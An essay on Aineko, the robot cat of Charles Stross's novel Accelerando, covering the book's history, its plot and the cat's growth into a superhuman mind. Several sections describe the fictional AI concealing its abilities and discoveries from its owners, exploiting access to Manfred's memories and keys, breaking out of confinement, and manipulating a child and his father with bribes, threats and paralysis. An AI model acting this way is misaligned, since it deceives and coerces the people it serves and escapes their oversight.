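# Aineko, the robot cat of Charles Stross's Accelerando

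## The novel, the Macx family and the robot cat

Aineko is a character in *Accelerando*, a science fiction novel that Charles Stross published in 2005. The title is the musical instruction to speed up. The story follows the Macx family from the 2010s to beyond the end of the century, as machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Aineko, the family's cat, starts as a robot pet and by the end is a superhuman intelligence that still has a cat's body and says it has steered three generations of its owners.

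### How the book came about

Stross is a British writer who worked as a programmer in the 1990s. Twenty years after the novel was published, he told AFP that it came from his job at a dot-com start-up that was growing exponentially and wearing him out. He wanted to "bottle up all the future shock" he was living with. It first appeared as nine linked stories in the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* between 2001 and 2004. Ace published them as a single novel in the United States on 5 July 2005, and Orbit published the British edition.

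A fix-up is a novel assembled from earlier stories, and Kirkus Reviews called *Accelerando* one when it appeared. Ace disliked the term, so Stross joked in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, an online interview hosted by Lebkowsky (2003), that the book was officially not a fix-up. He described it as "a multi-book series that's been through a car crusher". The first draft took five years. A later novel, *Glasshouse*, is set in the same universe several hundred years later.

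Stross also released the novel as a free download under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and share the text but not sell or alter it. By 17 June 2005, before the printed copies were in the shops, Irving (2005), in *Accelerando! is released to the wild*, was pointing readers to the download and urging them to buy the hardback as well. A year later, on 17 June, Locus (2006) announced that readers of *Locus*, the science fiction trade magazine, had voted it the best science fiction novel of the year. *Locus Awards 2006*, in the Science Fiction Awards Database, ranks it ahead of Dan Simmons's *Olympos* and Robert Charles Wilson's *Spin*, with Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* in eighth place.

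*Asimov's* published "Lobsters", the first of the nine stories, in its June 2001 issue, according to the Locus index of magazine fiction, and the novel's own publication note agrees. In the 2003 interview, Stross said he wrote the story in 1998 or early 1999. In May 2026, posting as cstross on the forum Hacker News, he said he wrote it in 1998 and mistakenly gave its publication year as 2002.

That note is less reliable on the later stories. It dates "Elector" to October/November 2004 and "Survivor" to December 2004, while *Locus* gives September and October/November. It dates "Router" to September 2002, but a *Locus* review of the time, reprinted by rrhorton (2019), gives October. The index lists "Survivor", the last chapter, as "drawn from the novel *Accelerando*", a label it gives to none of the others. The magazine's "Survivor" was apparently an extract from a book already written, which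 would mean that Stross wrote the cat's final appearance as the ending of a novel rather than as one more story in a series.

### Copies of people, and what replaces them

Nearly everything odd about the family follows from the assumption that a mind is software. An upload is a mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. The first uploads in the book are California spiny lobsters, and humans follow. A ghost is a software copy of a person, either running or stored. The original can send it on an errand and later merge it back in, along with its memories. Reinstantiation means starting a stored person up again, usually in a new body. The starship crew in the middle chapters rely on it as insurance. Before their copies go on into the unknown, they leave snapshots of themselves aboard, and a timer will revive the snapshots if nobody comes back.

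That unknown lies on the far side of a router, an alien device orbiting a brown dwarf, which is a body too small to burn hydrogen as a star does. The router belongs to a network of wormholes that carries travellers and messages across interstellar distances. The first human visitors go through it as data.

Meanwhile, at home, people and their machines have produced minds that no longer have much use for people. The characters call these posthumans the Vile Offspring. The novel's more respectful term for such minds is "weakly godlike intelligences", meaning that they far exceed human intelligence but still have to obey physics. The Offspring take the inner planets apart and rebuild them as computronium, matter organised solely for computing, which circles the sun in nested shells.

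Stross uses this process as the novel's clock. He explained in 2003 that the clock, which he took from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, measures the solar system's computing power per kilogram of its mass. *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects passages from the novel that show the scale. At what the book calls the moment of maximum change, about ten billion people are alive, eight in ten of them have joined the transformation, and Mercury is already gone. Somewhat later, the shells have used up barely a thousandth of the planets' mass and can already support a billion civilisations as complex as the one that preceded them. About two billion mostly unmodified humans scrape by on Earth with little idea of what has happened.

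These minds hate to leave home, which may be a weakness. According to the novel, advanced civilisations stay close to their own star because signals travel fastest and in the greatest volume there, and moving away would cut a mind off from everything that matters to it. Commenters on the LessWrong post found this hard to believe, and one worked out a financial contract that would make distant resources worth claiming even for very short-sighted agents. The plot depends on this reluctance, though, because it makes a dim brown dwarf three light-years away a plausible place to hide.

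### The family

Manfred Macx, the first of the three generations, calls himself a venture altruist. He invents things and gives the ideas away, and in the novel's opening sentence he is "on the road again, making strangers rich". His first wife, Pamela, works for the American tax service and disapproves. His second wife, Annette Dimarcos, works for the French rocket company Arianespace. Amber, the daughter of Manfred and Pamela, was frozen as an embryo and is born only after their marriage has broken down.

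Amber uploads herself and sends the copy to the router. The physical Amber stays behind, has a son called Sirhan with the engineer and imam Sadeq Khurasani, and dies. When the copy comes home, she meets Sirhan as a grown man who is genetically her son but whom she has no memory of bearing. Sirhan and his wife Rita later bring up Manni, a clone of Manfred, so Sirhan is in effect raising his own grandfather.

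| Person | Place in the family | Copies and versions |
|---|---|---|
| Manfred Macx | Founder of the line | Survives into the later chapters as software and in new bodies; Manni is his clone |
| Pamela | Manfred's first wife, Amber's mother | Turns up again at Saturn, late in the century |
| Annette Dimarcos | Manfred's second wife | Turns up again at Saturn |
| Amber Macx | Daughter of Manfred and Pamela | Two: the original, who stays and dies, and the upload, who travels and returns |
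| Sadeq Khurasani | Father of Sirhan | Two: the original, who stays and dies, and an upload among the starship's crew |
| Sirhan al-Khurasani | Son of the original Amber and the original Sadeq | Meets the other Amber as an adult |
| Rita | Sirhan's wife | |
| Manni | Child of Sirhan and Rita's household | A clone of Manfred, growing up while Manfred is still about |

Aineko outlasts most of the people listed in the table. It lives first in Manfred's household, then accompanies Amber, and still visits the family when Manni is a small boy.

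### The plot, from Amsterdam to Hyundai +4904/-56

"Lobsters" opens in Amsterdam, where Manfred takes a phone call from what claims to be a Russian artificial intelligence that wants to defect. The callers turn out to be the uploaded lobsters, and he finds them work in space. Pamela, determined to control him, makes him marry her and father a child. In "Troubadour", three years later, he is moving around Europe to avoid the divorce lawyers, and begins a relationship with Annette. In "Tourist", a mugger in Edinburgh steals the wearable computers that hold much of his memory, and he has to work out who he is. The cat is his pet throughout these years, and while he is occupied it begins studying encrypted signals from outside the solar system.

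"Halo" moves the story to Jupiter. The teenage Amber has escaped her mother, Pamela, by selling herself into slavery to a company that she secretly owns, and when Pamela pursues her through Islamic law she declares herself the sovereign of her own small state. The signals, decoded by now, lead to the router. In "Router" a starship the size of a drinks can, the *Field Circus*, reaches the brown dwarf Hyundai +4904/-56 with Amber, sixty-two other uploads and Aineko on board. Scavenging aliens attack them there, and a few of the crew go through the router. In "Nightfall" they are imprisoned inside the abandoned computing shells of another civilisation, where the inhabitants treat newcomers as currency. The cat gets them out, and they buy their passage home from an alien corporation that has taken the shape of a slug.

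Home has become a city floating in the atmosphere of Saturn. There, in "Curator", Amber meets Sirhan and learns that she is bankrupt, and software bailiffs arrive to repossess her and the cat. In "Elector" she runs for office on a plan to flee the Vile Offspring, and loses. The lobsters, now a power in their own right, offer ships to anyone who still wants to go. "Survivor" takes place a few centuries later, in the settlements the refugees have built around Hyundai. Manni is playing there when Aineko returns with a proposal for Manfred and promises to leave the family for good if he agrees.

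### The name

Stross (2003), in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, explained that he adapted the name from Aibo, Sony's robot dog, making it "Aineko" for "AI cat"; *neko* is Japanese for "cat". Someone later told him that the name would also translate as "beautiful cat", which pleased him. A Japanese speaker would more likely hear "beloved cat", since the most common word pronounced *ai* means "love".

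The pun on "Aibo" is hard to reconcile with the dates. Sony announced the Aibo under that name in May 1999, and Stross remembers finishing "Lobsters" by early 1999 at the latest. Either the cat got its name in a later draft, before the story was published in June 2001, or the story is a little younger than he recalls. Either way, Stross was imagining what might become of a toy that was in the shops, or about to be, rather than predicting the robot pet.

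The first Aibo was a simple toy that walked on four legs, followed a pink ball with its camera and reacted to a pat on the head with a programmed display of mood. The 2000 model could recognise a few dozen spoken words, and owners could load new behaviour into it from a memory card, but it could not hold a conversation.

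## How the toy becomes a superhuman intelligence

The cat that Manfred Macx unpacks in his Amsterdam hotel room does little more than a real Aibo could. It mews, rubs its head against his ankle, runs on cells that he has to charge, and hides under the dresser when he is upset. By the end of the novel, the cat visits his family through an avatar, a body that a much larger mind uses to deal with people. Its owners underestimate it at nearly every step along the way, and it rarely corrects them.

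| Chapter | What the cat can do | What its owners believe | What it keeps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lobsters" | Imitate a pet, react to Manfred's moods, take on new neural networks | It is a toy, and an embarrassingly lifelike one | Nothing that the reader sees |
| "Troubadour" | Keep watch, collect luggage, translate, feed Manfred data | It is a handy gadget; working AI is still to come | How little Manfred's distress matters to it |
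| "Tourist" | Converse, search networks, run an alien program | It is an ill-tempered gadget that has to obey an override | Its copy of the second alien signal, and the program that answers it |
| "Halo" | Explain a legal scheme, plan an escape, coach a space flight | It talks well, perhaps with no mind behind the talk | Its private work on the signal |
| "Router" | Run as several copies at once, interpret alien code | It is conscious, as Amber now accepts | Less than before: it tells Amber about the signal |
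| "Nightfall" | Free the crew from captors in an alien computing system | It is an ally who understands alien software | Its steering of the family |
| "Curator" | Come home from the alien network intact | To Amber's creditors, it is something to repossess | Its steering of the family |
| "Elector" | Serve as executive of the floating cities | It is fit for high office | Its steering of the family |
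| "Survivor" | Act through an avatar and, by its own account, steer three generations | It is dangerous enough that its departure is worth a bargain | Most of itself, which stays out of sight behind the avatar |

### Kittens in the machine

Stross at first writes "the Aineko", as if it were an appliance. It is a recent Sony model, and Manfred uses his spare minutes to extend its neural networks with an open-source development kit. A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its owner can keep training it and copy what it has learned into a better machine. Everything the cat later becomes depends on Sony having sold it in a form that buyers could alter.

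Someone keeps sending Manfred dead kittens. He finds the latest in a box outside his hotel room, with its brain scooped out. Later, over drinks, Pamela lets slip where such brains might go. She is in Amsterdam to see Jim Bezier, a rich tax exile with a brain tumour, whose laboratory uploaded the lobsters and has since moved on to cats. Bezier hopes to pay his taxes by giving the Pentagon uploaded cats as guidance systems for smart bombs. The bomb would show the cat its target disguised as a mouse or a bird. Manfred is appalled. He says cats are solitary killers, and one with intelligence and no upbringing would be too dangerous to have around. Pamela answers that they are only software that could run on another machine, such as his Aineko. In the last lines of the chapter, she sets down another box outside his door.

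Stross does not show anyone loading a kitten into the robot. When the robot cowers under the dresser, Manfred uneasily imagines that the dead kitten's neural map is padding out its plastic skull, but he doesn't pursue the thought. Stross confirms it two chapters later, in "Tourist", with a brief mention of "all the kittens it absorbed in its youth". He does not say there how many there were, or how much of a kitten's mind survived. In "Troubadour" the sleeping cat dreams of laser-guided mice, which hints that Bezier's weapons research ended up inside it.

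### New bodies, and the run of Manfred's mind

In *Troubadour* (Stross, 2005), set three years after Amsterdam, the cat watches for intruders from Manfred's pillow at night. By day it collects his baggage and meets him at St Pancras station, tries to translate for him on a politician's doorstep in Rome, and displays diagrams in his glasses. It is now "more cat than robot", partly because of Pamela, whose hobby is the anatomy of the feline nervous system.

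Aineko is an unreliable guard because anyone with the right equipment can still switch it off, despite what it has gained from the kittens and the extra networks. When two gangsters from the music industry force their way into Annette's flat in Paris, the cat wakes Manfred by butting him above the eye, then goes limp on the floor until they have left. His glasses fill with static at the same moment, so the intruders have probably jammed both the cat and the glasses.

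Part of Manfred's mind also runs on the cat every night. Some of his thinking happens outside his skull, in a cloud of software agents that the novel calls his metacortex. The agents research things for him and report back while he sleeps, and they borrow computing time from any convenient machine, including the cat on his pillow. He does not seem to wonder whether the cat might also be drawing on his mind. At the end of the chapter he tells Annette that society will need legal defences for the day "when we develop a working AI", as though that day were some way off.

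By "Tourist", eight years after Amsterdam, the cat is in its third body and can hold a conversation, though it is usually rude. Annette seems to have paid for this body, since the cat reminds her that she knew about its maintenance needs when she bought it. The fur is thick and lifelike, apart from a manufacturer's web address on the flank. The cat has no saliva or stomach, but tiny probes under its tongue replace lost hairs as it washes. It also has fast optical networking, sees in infrared and microwave, and uses its tail as an antenna. Annette notices that it becomes "more realistically uncooperative with every hardware upgrade".

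She has noticed the mechanism, though she takes it for a joke about cats. Each time the family replaces the body, the trained network moves across with everything it has learned, and the new machine gives it more computing power. In "Lobsters", Stross puts new processors at about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a human brain's computing power. He gives no comparable figure for the cat, either then or when it reaches its third body, so a reader can tell that it is catching up with its owners but not when it matches their intelligence.

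Aineko's other resource is Manfred's memory. After the mugging in "Tourist", Manfred downloads some public opinions and rants from his backups, but his private memories stay locked until he can prove his identity with a biometric check and an exchange of cryptographic keys. Aineko has his keys. In Amsterdam he had put most of them in the hotel safe, but now, Stross writes, he trusts the cat implicitly, "which is unwise", because Pamela has tampered with it. Aineko can therefore get into the private memories that Manfred was locked out of that day.

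Annette still has one way to control the cat, a spoken command override. When it refuses to discuss Manfred's disappearance, she uses the override to make it hand over its log of the past eight hours. It hisses an insult, freezes and complies. The log shows Manfred leaving under his own power and looking normal. She doesn't ask for older records because she has no reason to.

### The signal that was a wiring diagram

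It is hard to say what she might have found in a longer log, because the cat does its most important work that night. Two years earlier, astronomers and the lobsters' colony on a comet had picked up two signals from outside the solar system. The first, from more than a hundred light-years away, is public knowledge. Arianespace's management hushed up the second, from less than three light-years away, to study it for commercial advantage. Together the signals total a few million bytes. They do not repeat, their length does not seem to be a prime number, and nothing in them describes their format. Annette has a copy of the second and lets her implants work on it in the background.

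While she and Manfred lie talking in bed, the cat tunnels out through the network, fetches another sample from a pirate file server and finds that it differs from hers. It copies her file and begins analyzing it. Before long a process running inside the cat asks a question that no human grammar could express, and the cat tells its "passenger" to watch and wait: "They'll figure out what we are sooner or later." The only outward sign is a brief flicker in Manfred's glasses.

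In "Router", two chapters later, the cat finally tells Amber what it did. Human specialists had spent years looking for prime numbers in the second signal. When that failed, they tried to breed a simple computing machine that could run it without halting at once. Both methods assumed that the senders wrote in a code of their own, whereas the cat assumed that they had replied in one of ours. In "Lobsters", Manfred had arranged to have the uploaded lobsters transmitted by radio into deep space, as insurance against their extinction, so the only example of earthly thinking that any alien could have received was the nervous system of a spiny lobster. The cat read the signal as a map of connections between components of that kind, built an emulator to match, and got it working on the 741st attempt.

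At that point Aineko had a translator. The cat calls it a protocol stack, the layered software that lets machines on a network understand one another. This one lets a newcomer join the aliens' network. It has to learn to think like a human first, so its makers added a lobster's neural network to make it compatible with us. The cat paraphrases the program's greeting as "compile me on your leader". Amber refuses to let it into her mind. She has only the cat's word that it kept the program in a sandbox, a sealed computing space where untrusted software can run without reaching anything outside, and that it has had plenty of time to check for hidden traps.

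The cat tells her the solution was obvious, just not to humans. That is a little unfair to Manfred. In "Tourist" he already suspects that the second signal answers the lobster transmission sent about nine years earlier, and he calls it an "exchange embassy". He was right about the sender and the occasion, but he didn't think to treat the message as something to build rather than read. A machine made partly out of uploaded animals might well find that step easier, and the cat partly credits Pamela's work on its wiring.

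The cat tells Amber that it has carried the program for precisely 216,429,052 seconds, "just under six years", but that many seconds is nearly seven years. Neither figure fits the scene in Edinburgh, which by the novel's other dates took place at least thirteen years earlier. The cat might be lying, but it would gain little, since in the same conversation it admits to keeping the discovery from Manfred because he treated it as a house pet. An author's slip is more likely. Stross makes a similar mistake in "Halo", where he calls eighteen million seconds almost a tenth of a year on Jupiter, though they come to about a twentieth.

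### On Amber's ship

In "Halo", Manfred puts the cat into hibernation and sends it to Amber by courier on her birthday, together with the printer and the papers that will let her escape her mother. It makes real cat noises, which her implants turn into speech. It walks her through the instructions and grumpily warns her that it is a perverse beast whom nobody should trust.

However, the cat goes well beyond the instructions. The scheme would send Amber to her father in Paris, but the cat recommends Jupiter instead. It also tells Amber, a child who has yet to learn what helium-three is, that her father's friends have decoded the public signal and found directions to the nearest router. A news bulletin in this chapter, set some years later, still describes the signals as undeciphered, so the cat evidently knows things that the wider world does not.

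Amber partly sees through Aineko. She recognises that it is scheming and suspects that there is "a yawning vacuum behind those semantic networks" if one digs deep enough, but she takes it along anyway. It reminds her to breathe steadily before the descent to her own small moon, then snores in its pressurised container on the way down. After she becomes a queen, it sleeps on the back of her throne. When Sadeq arrives to judge her mother's lawsuit, the cat offers him the job of ship's theologian, in terms that make refusing seem sensible.

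Aboard the starship in "Router", Aineko no longer has a physical body and is software, like the rest of the crew. It can be in two places at once. One copy mocks the lovesick Pierre in a simulated bar while another talks to Amber in her private rooms. It knows how long remains before the ship must begin to slow, and it keeps up with the news from home better than Pierre does. It still has some of its old animal behavior, as when it tells Pierre that if it cared about humans it would have to kick sand over them, then looks faintly confused and corrects itself to "bury".

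Aineko's move into software undermines the first three chapters' explanation of its growth. Nobody can buy it new bodies any more, and it has to share the ship's tiny computer with the whole crew, which can't be expanded between the stars. Of the causes Stross gives, only contact with alien programs and networks can still be adding much.

### When did it become conscious?

Amber raises this question during the conversation about the signal. Until a couple of years before, she had thought the cat was a "zimboe", the novel's word for a thing that has no awareness but is programmed to claim it. She now thinks she was wrong. But she reflects that engineered consciousness did not exist when her parents first worked on the cat, and that one school of AI researchers still denies that it exists. She says that Manfred couldn't have known the cat was conscious back then, and asks whether he did. The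 cat glares at her, narrows its eyes and doesn't answer.

So the novel dates Amber's change of mind but not the event itself. The narration suggests that the cat has an inner life early on. In "Troubadour" it knows that Manfred is suffering, but doesn't care so long as its power supply is clean. In "Tourist" it remembers old quarrels, resents Manfred's habit of putting humans at the centre of things, and feels "an urge that it can't articulate".

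These descriptions are weaker evidence of consciousness than they look, because Stross writes about other objects the same way. In the same chapter as the indifferent cat, Manfred buys a suitcase that answers him bashfully, peeps coyly from behind a dressing table and keens with despair. Lost luggage cries out for its owners. A reader who accepts the cat's irritation as proof of consciousness should also accept the suitcase's despair as proof.

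The cat's own testimony is no better as evidence. Its grudge about being treated as a pet implies that it was already conscious when it lived with Manfred, but a well-made zimboe would show the same grudge. Amber gives no particular reason for having stopped doubting, but years of living with the cat seem to have convinced her when no argument could.

The kittens may offer a way round the difficulty. In "Lobsters", Manfred insists that the uploaded lobsters are sentient, and he describes Bezier's kittens as prisoners whom the laboratory raises to sentience only to condemn them. If he is right, and if the cat really absorbed those kittens, then the toy may have contained some consciousness almost from the beginning, copied from animals that already had it. Amber's remark that nobody had yet engineered a conscious machine would still be true. Stross includes all the parts of this explanation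 but never connects them, and it doesn't explain how a robot full of frightened kittens became the creature that decodes the signal.

In "Tourist", Manfred argues for a law that would recognise every kind of mind, but he doesn't ask whether Aineko has one. He is listing the claimants, including thinking corporations, people who leave group minds and the uploaded dead, when the cat climbs out of Annette's bag in front of him and starts to wash. He adds "A-life experiments who think they're the real thing" (A-life is short for artificial life) and moves on to aliens.

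### Captives, creditors and an avatar

So far the cat's best work has been private, and Amber has had to take its account on trust. In "Nightfall", the cat frees the captives on the far side of the router, and other people's lives depend on its success. The program from the signal partly prepares a reader for this, since the cat has lived for years beside software meant to connect strangers to that network, while the humans have barely met it. But a translator that helps visitors talk to their hosts doesn't explain how the cat can defeat those hosts on their own machines. This is the widest gap in the story of the cat's growth.

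Aineko's legal standing has not kept pace with its intelligence. The bailiffs in "Curator" mean to repossess the cat along with Amber, treating it as property, much as its owners always have. Manfred bought it in a shop and later posted it to his daughter, and Annette bought it a body. Manfred campaigned for a law to settle what minds are entitled to, but the bailiffs plan to seize a mind to recover a debt.

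In "Elector", Aineko has risen from an item on a creditor's list to an executive of Saturn's floating cities. Amber, who once ruled a small state while the cat dozed on her throne, now has to ask for votes in the cities it helps govern.

A few centuries later, in "Survivor", the thing that walks up to the child Manni still looks like a cat, but it is only the part of Aineko that deals with people. Nobody can freeze it with a spoken command or leave it limp on the carpet any more. It still has limits. It says it is not omniscient, and it cannot break into the temple that stores the dead. It also fears a message that may be hostile, and this fear is part of its business with Manfred. Yet when it was far weaker and hiding its hobby from its owners, it ran an unknown alien program hundreds of times and declared it safe.

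## How the cat hides its ability and predicts its owners

Aineko still appears as a cat in the last chapter, *Survivor*, and the shape disarms most people. They relax, talk as if it can't understand them, and don't wonder what it wants. Rita recoils when she finds it beside her son, because she knows what is behind the avatar (Stross, 2005).

### What people do around a cat

In "Nightfall", the seventeen-year-old Amber is resting after a meal at another colony near Jupiter, with Aineko in her lap. Her host, Monica, mentions that Manfred has been talking about coming there. The cat stops purring and gives Monica an accusing look, but the women keep talking. Within a minute or so the cat hears that Manfred is thinking of uploading himself, and that Amber wants her officials to keep out both her parents and Annette. Amber would probably not have said so much in front of an adviser whose loyalty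 she doubted.

The same chapter goes back to Hong Kong, where Amber, aged eleven, loses the cat to a thief who slashes her shoulder bag. She tells the police that he took her "Hello Kitty", because she fears what they will do if they learn what it really is. They arrest her on suspicion of shoplifting, and she sobs in the cell for an hour. Her lie works on them largely because her grief is real. Then a detective produces a wet cardboard box, and the cat puts its head out and asks what took her so long. Stross does not explain the escape here. Much later, after freeing the crew beyond the router, the cat credits Pamela's cracking tools, self-extending software for breaking into other systems, and asks Amber whether she remembers Hong Kong. Apparently it had let itself out there.

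People who know exactly what Aineko is make the same mistake. "Curator" includes a wedding picture of Sadeq and the Amber who stayed at home. The couple have more firepower than a twentieth-century superpower, and the smug-looking cat curled at their feet is the custodian of the locks on their big lasers. In "Router", the other Amber demands that a delegation of aliens, who have come aboard in the bodies of giant lobsters, show her their real selves. Aineko is sitting at the foot of her throne and has just helped her to see through the lobsters, but she doesn't think of making the same demand of the cat.

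Manfred and Pamela had an extra reason not to look closely at the cat, since each assumed that one of them controlled it. Manfred thought it was his pet. Pamela, who tampered with it at each upgrade, meant it to break into his network of trusted contacts, copying itself as it went. In "Router" the cat tells Amber that it never carried out the attack, because Pamela had annoyed it too: "I don't like people who try to use me." Pamela does not conclude that the cat acts for itself. Decades later she gives her lawyer its access keys, and at Saturn she still complains to Sirhan that the cat was hers until Manfred reprogrammed it to lead their daughter astray. She calls it a vengeful beast, but when it does something she dislikes, she assumes a human told it to.

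In "Survivor", the narrator stops the story to wonder whether anyone in the family ever thought to ask what Aineko wanted. Sirhan and Manfred both ask in that chapter, but only after the cat has come to tell them.

### The child who notices

Manni, who is about seven, is stalking a toy donkey around a public square when Aineko crawls out from under a wheelbarrow. He asks City, the software that runs the place, what the strange animal is. City asks him what he is looking at, so it apparently cannot see the cat. Aineko then speaks to Manni by innerspeech, the silent channel between people's implants, and asks him to take it to his father. Manni refuses and pokes his spear at the cat's nose.

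Aineko next offers to tell Manni a story afterwards, but Manni, who can tell when someone is manipulating him, says he doesn't care. The cat then threatens to rip his face off, and a moment later it is winding round his ankles and purring, as if the threat had been a joke. Manni shouts for his mother and accidentally broadcasts the shout, which brings Rita running from light-years away.

Aineko tries a bribe, a threat and a show of affection, the usual ways to manipulate a child, but goes through them so fast that Manni can see them for what they are. Its body has the exact proportions of a domestic cat, but Manni has never met one. He is used to toys with big eyes, so Aineko's head and eyes look too small to him and its claws too sharp. The disguise depends on the audience having grown up with pets, as Manfred did.

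The cat loses little by this. It sounds resigned when it says "Mom will do", but within a minute it has the attention of an adult, which is what it wanted. It could also use force. When Manni tries to spear it, the spear turns to glass and shatters, and when it finds him later in the children's underground battlefield, it uses special privileges on the city's systems to lock his arms and legs in place. It doesn't need to coax a seven-year-old, so it presumably prefers to, since a child who willingly leads a cat home causes less alarm than one who arrives paralysed.

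Aineko begins in the same mild way with the parents. It promises Rita not to cause any trouble. It asks to borrow the household assembler, the machine that makes whatever the family needs, to make a little something for a friend. The friend turns out to be Pamela, and the little something is apparently her new body. Aineko tells Sirhan that it just wants to play with the boy.

### Frightening Sirhan on purpose

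Once Sirhan has the cat alone in his study, it drops the pretence and says, "I've come for the boy." He refuses, breaks off partway through his next sentence, and asks to start again, since he assumes the cat already knows what he was going to say. Aineko agrees, then tells him that it understands other minds better than he does, that its model of human consciousness is complete, and that it can think beyond the limits that confine him.

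Sirhan, badly frightened, splits off a crowd of partial ghosts to examine the problem. They ask why Aineko is boasting of its powers now, when it gains nothing by doing so. The cat normally hides those powers behind a friendly manner and arranges its conversations so that people do what it wants and think it was their own idea.

Aineko answers that it expected Sirhan to react as a threatened parent, and preferred to set off that reaction early and in private "rather than risk it exploding in my face" during the delicate part. The confession is therefore manipulation too, like the purring. Aineko gives up a disguise that no longer works on Sirhan, and gets his anger out of the way before the meeting with Manfred, the real purpose of the visit.

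Sirhan's fear of losing his son also changes what he considers a reasonable request. Aineko says it came for the boy, then points out that it never said it would *take* him. It wants something from Manfred, and the boy is only a way to reach him. When the cat later tells the assembled family that it needs a copy of Manfred, Sirhan asks incredulously, "Is that all?" After that fear, copying a grandfather he has seen copied many times sounds like a small favour. Manfred, who would be copied, disagrees. Salespeople sometimes make an outrageous demand first, then settle for the one they wanted all along. Stross doesn't say that Aineko is using this trick, but it would explain Sirhan's reaction.

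A clever human could have planned everything in the conversation. Predicting that a father will react badly when a stranger comes for his son doesn't require a complete model of consciousness. The cat claims a much greater power than it uses here, and the case for believing in that power comes mainly from Pamela.

### Pamela's theory of the mind

Pamela delivers her lecture on how well a posthuman can simulate people to one of Manni's copies, an adult ghost who has been living in a simulation. He hangs in darkness as she speaks, unable to move or breathe. The original Pamela died long ago, and this one is a simulation the cat built from its own memories, so she is not a neutral expert.

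Her subject is theory of mind, the ability to work out what another mind believes, wants and will do. Psychologists test young children for it with a scene in which a character puts a sweet in a box and leaves, and someone moves the sweet to a drawer. The child is then asked where the character will look when she returns. Three-year-olds tend to say the drawer, because that is where the sweet is. Five-year-olds usually say the box, because they can keep track of the character's mistaken belief as well as the sweet's real location.

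Pamela thinks that this ability began with hunting, and she builds it up in stages:

1. A predator that can simulate its prey has an advantage. A cat creeping up on a mouse does better if it can work out which way the mouse will run when it notices.
2. Prey that can anticipate the predator have an advantage in turn, so each side drives the other to model it better.
3. One kind of social ape turned the skill on its own companions, which made signalling more useful and let the group work together.
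4. The same apes then turned it on themselves and began to simulate their own inner states. Signalling and introspection together gave them human consciousness, with language as a bonus, since they could now tell one another about their inner states as well as about approaching lions.

She says posthumans understand people better than humans do. Humans think they know why other people act as they do, but they are often wrong. A posthuman can build an accurate internal model of a person, inner states included, that is as capable as the original.

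The argument is weakest at its first step. Pamela says that a simulation of the mouse is the easiest way to explain the cat's behaviour, then treats the simulation as certain. A cat could hunt just as well using a few learned habits, such as blocking the gap under the skirting board, without any idea that the mouse has a point of view. The fourth step gives a possible use for self-knowledge but no reason why having it should feel like anything. Neither gap weakens her conclusion about Aineko much. Even if consciousness arose in some other way, a sufficiently good model of a person would still predict that person, which leaves the question of where Aineko could have got one.

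### Why the memory devices matter

She answers that the family gave it one. For years, before anyone realised what Aineko would become, it had full access to their memory prostheses, the wearable computers and software that did part of their remembering. Manfred ran some of his thinking on the cat at night and trusted it with his keys.

In "Lobsters", Manfred has to take in more than a megabyte of text and several gigabytes of sound and video a day just to keep up. Over the eight years between Amsterdam and Edinburgh, the text alone would come to about three gigabytes, or several thousand long novels. The devices also held what he looked up, whom he wrote to, what he decided and what he said about it afterwards.

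An ordinary acquaintance sees what a person does and has to guess at the reasons. Someone with access to the person's devices can also see what the person knew at the time, which three-year-olds tend to misjudge in false-belief tests. Years of such records contain thousands of examples of how the person responded to a situation. The cat could have predicted each evening what Manfred would do the next day, checked the prediction, and corrected its model. Stross never shows it doing this, but no other method would make better use of its access to Manfred.

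Other characters know how dangerous such access is. Sirhan could search the mental archives of the guests at his museum in "Curator", but he holds back because he respects what he regards as the one great taboo to appear since the twentieth century. Spy agencies had mined people's memories in the 2020s and 2030s, and the backlash made freedom of thought sacred. Under the law of Amber's small state, trapping a copy of someone in a simulation to record their responses counts as assault. Lovers may consent to exchange models of each other. Pierre carries a miniature Amber in his head, far more accurate than anything a lover could have built before uploading, and she keeps one of him. She tries not to consult hers too often, because it isn't good to second-guess your lover every time.

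Aineko's arrangement with Manfred had none of these protections, and it was one-sided. Manfred had no detailed mental model of Aineko, only a general impression of cats.

### The Turing Oracle

In the grandest part of its boast in Sirhan's study, Aineko tells him that he might well suspect it of using a Turing Oracle to think its way around his "halting states". A program halts when it finishes. Some programs never halt, because they loop or search for ever for something that doesn't exist. The halting problem is to decide in advance, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt.

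The mathematician Alan Turing laid the basis for the proof that no program can do this, in a paper of 1936. The usual modern version is short. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that always gives the right answer. Then it is easy to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and works like this:

1. D asks H whether P would halt if it received its own text as input.
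2. If H answers that P would halt, D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers that P would run for ever, D halts at once.

Suppose D is given its own text. If D halts, H's answer must have been that it would run for ever. If D runs for ever, H's answer must have been that it would halt. H is wrong in both cases, so an H that is never wrong cannot exist.

Turing also imagined an oracle, a device that supplies the answers H cannot. To find out whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes, a mathematician could write a program that tries the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception, then ask the oracle whether the program halts. But the oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs. If programs can consult the oracle too, the proof about D also applies to them, so two minds with oracles could not fully predict each other.

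In "Router", Stross has researchers build experimental oracles out of entangled quantum circuits. Real quantum computers could not serve as such oracles, because an ordinary computer can reproduce whatever they do, though much more slowly, and neither kind can solve the halting problem. Within the novel, then, Aineko might own an oracle, but the text says only that Sirhan *might suspect* the cat of using one. In the bargain with Manfred, the novel also uses the term, loosely at best, for an alien message that claims to come from another copy of him.

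"Halting states" is also ambiguous, because elsewhere in the novel it is slang for death. Beyond the router, a ghost tells Amber that many other humans "reached halting state long since", and Pamela calls old-fashioned death the halting state of all life. A father who has just heard that the cat has come for his son could take the phrase as a computer science term or as a threat.

### Whether predicting Sirhan needs one

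The halting problem doesn't, at least in principle, prevent the cat from predicting a person. The problem is unsolvable because a program may use an unlimited amount of memory, but a brain is finite, and so is a computer running a copy of one. A closed, deterministic machine with a finite number of states must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself for ever. Anyone who can simulate it for long enough will find out which, though this could take an absurdly long time, since even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

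The cat wants to know what Sirhan will say in the next ten seconds, not whether his thoughts will go on forever. To find out, it only needs to run its model of him through ten seconds of simulated time, faster than he runs himself.

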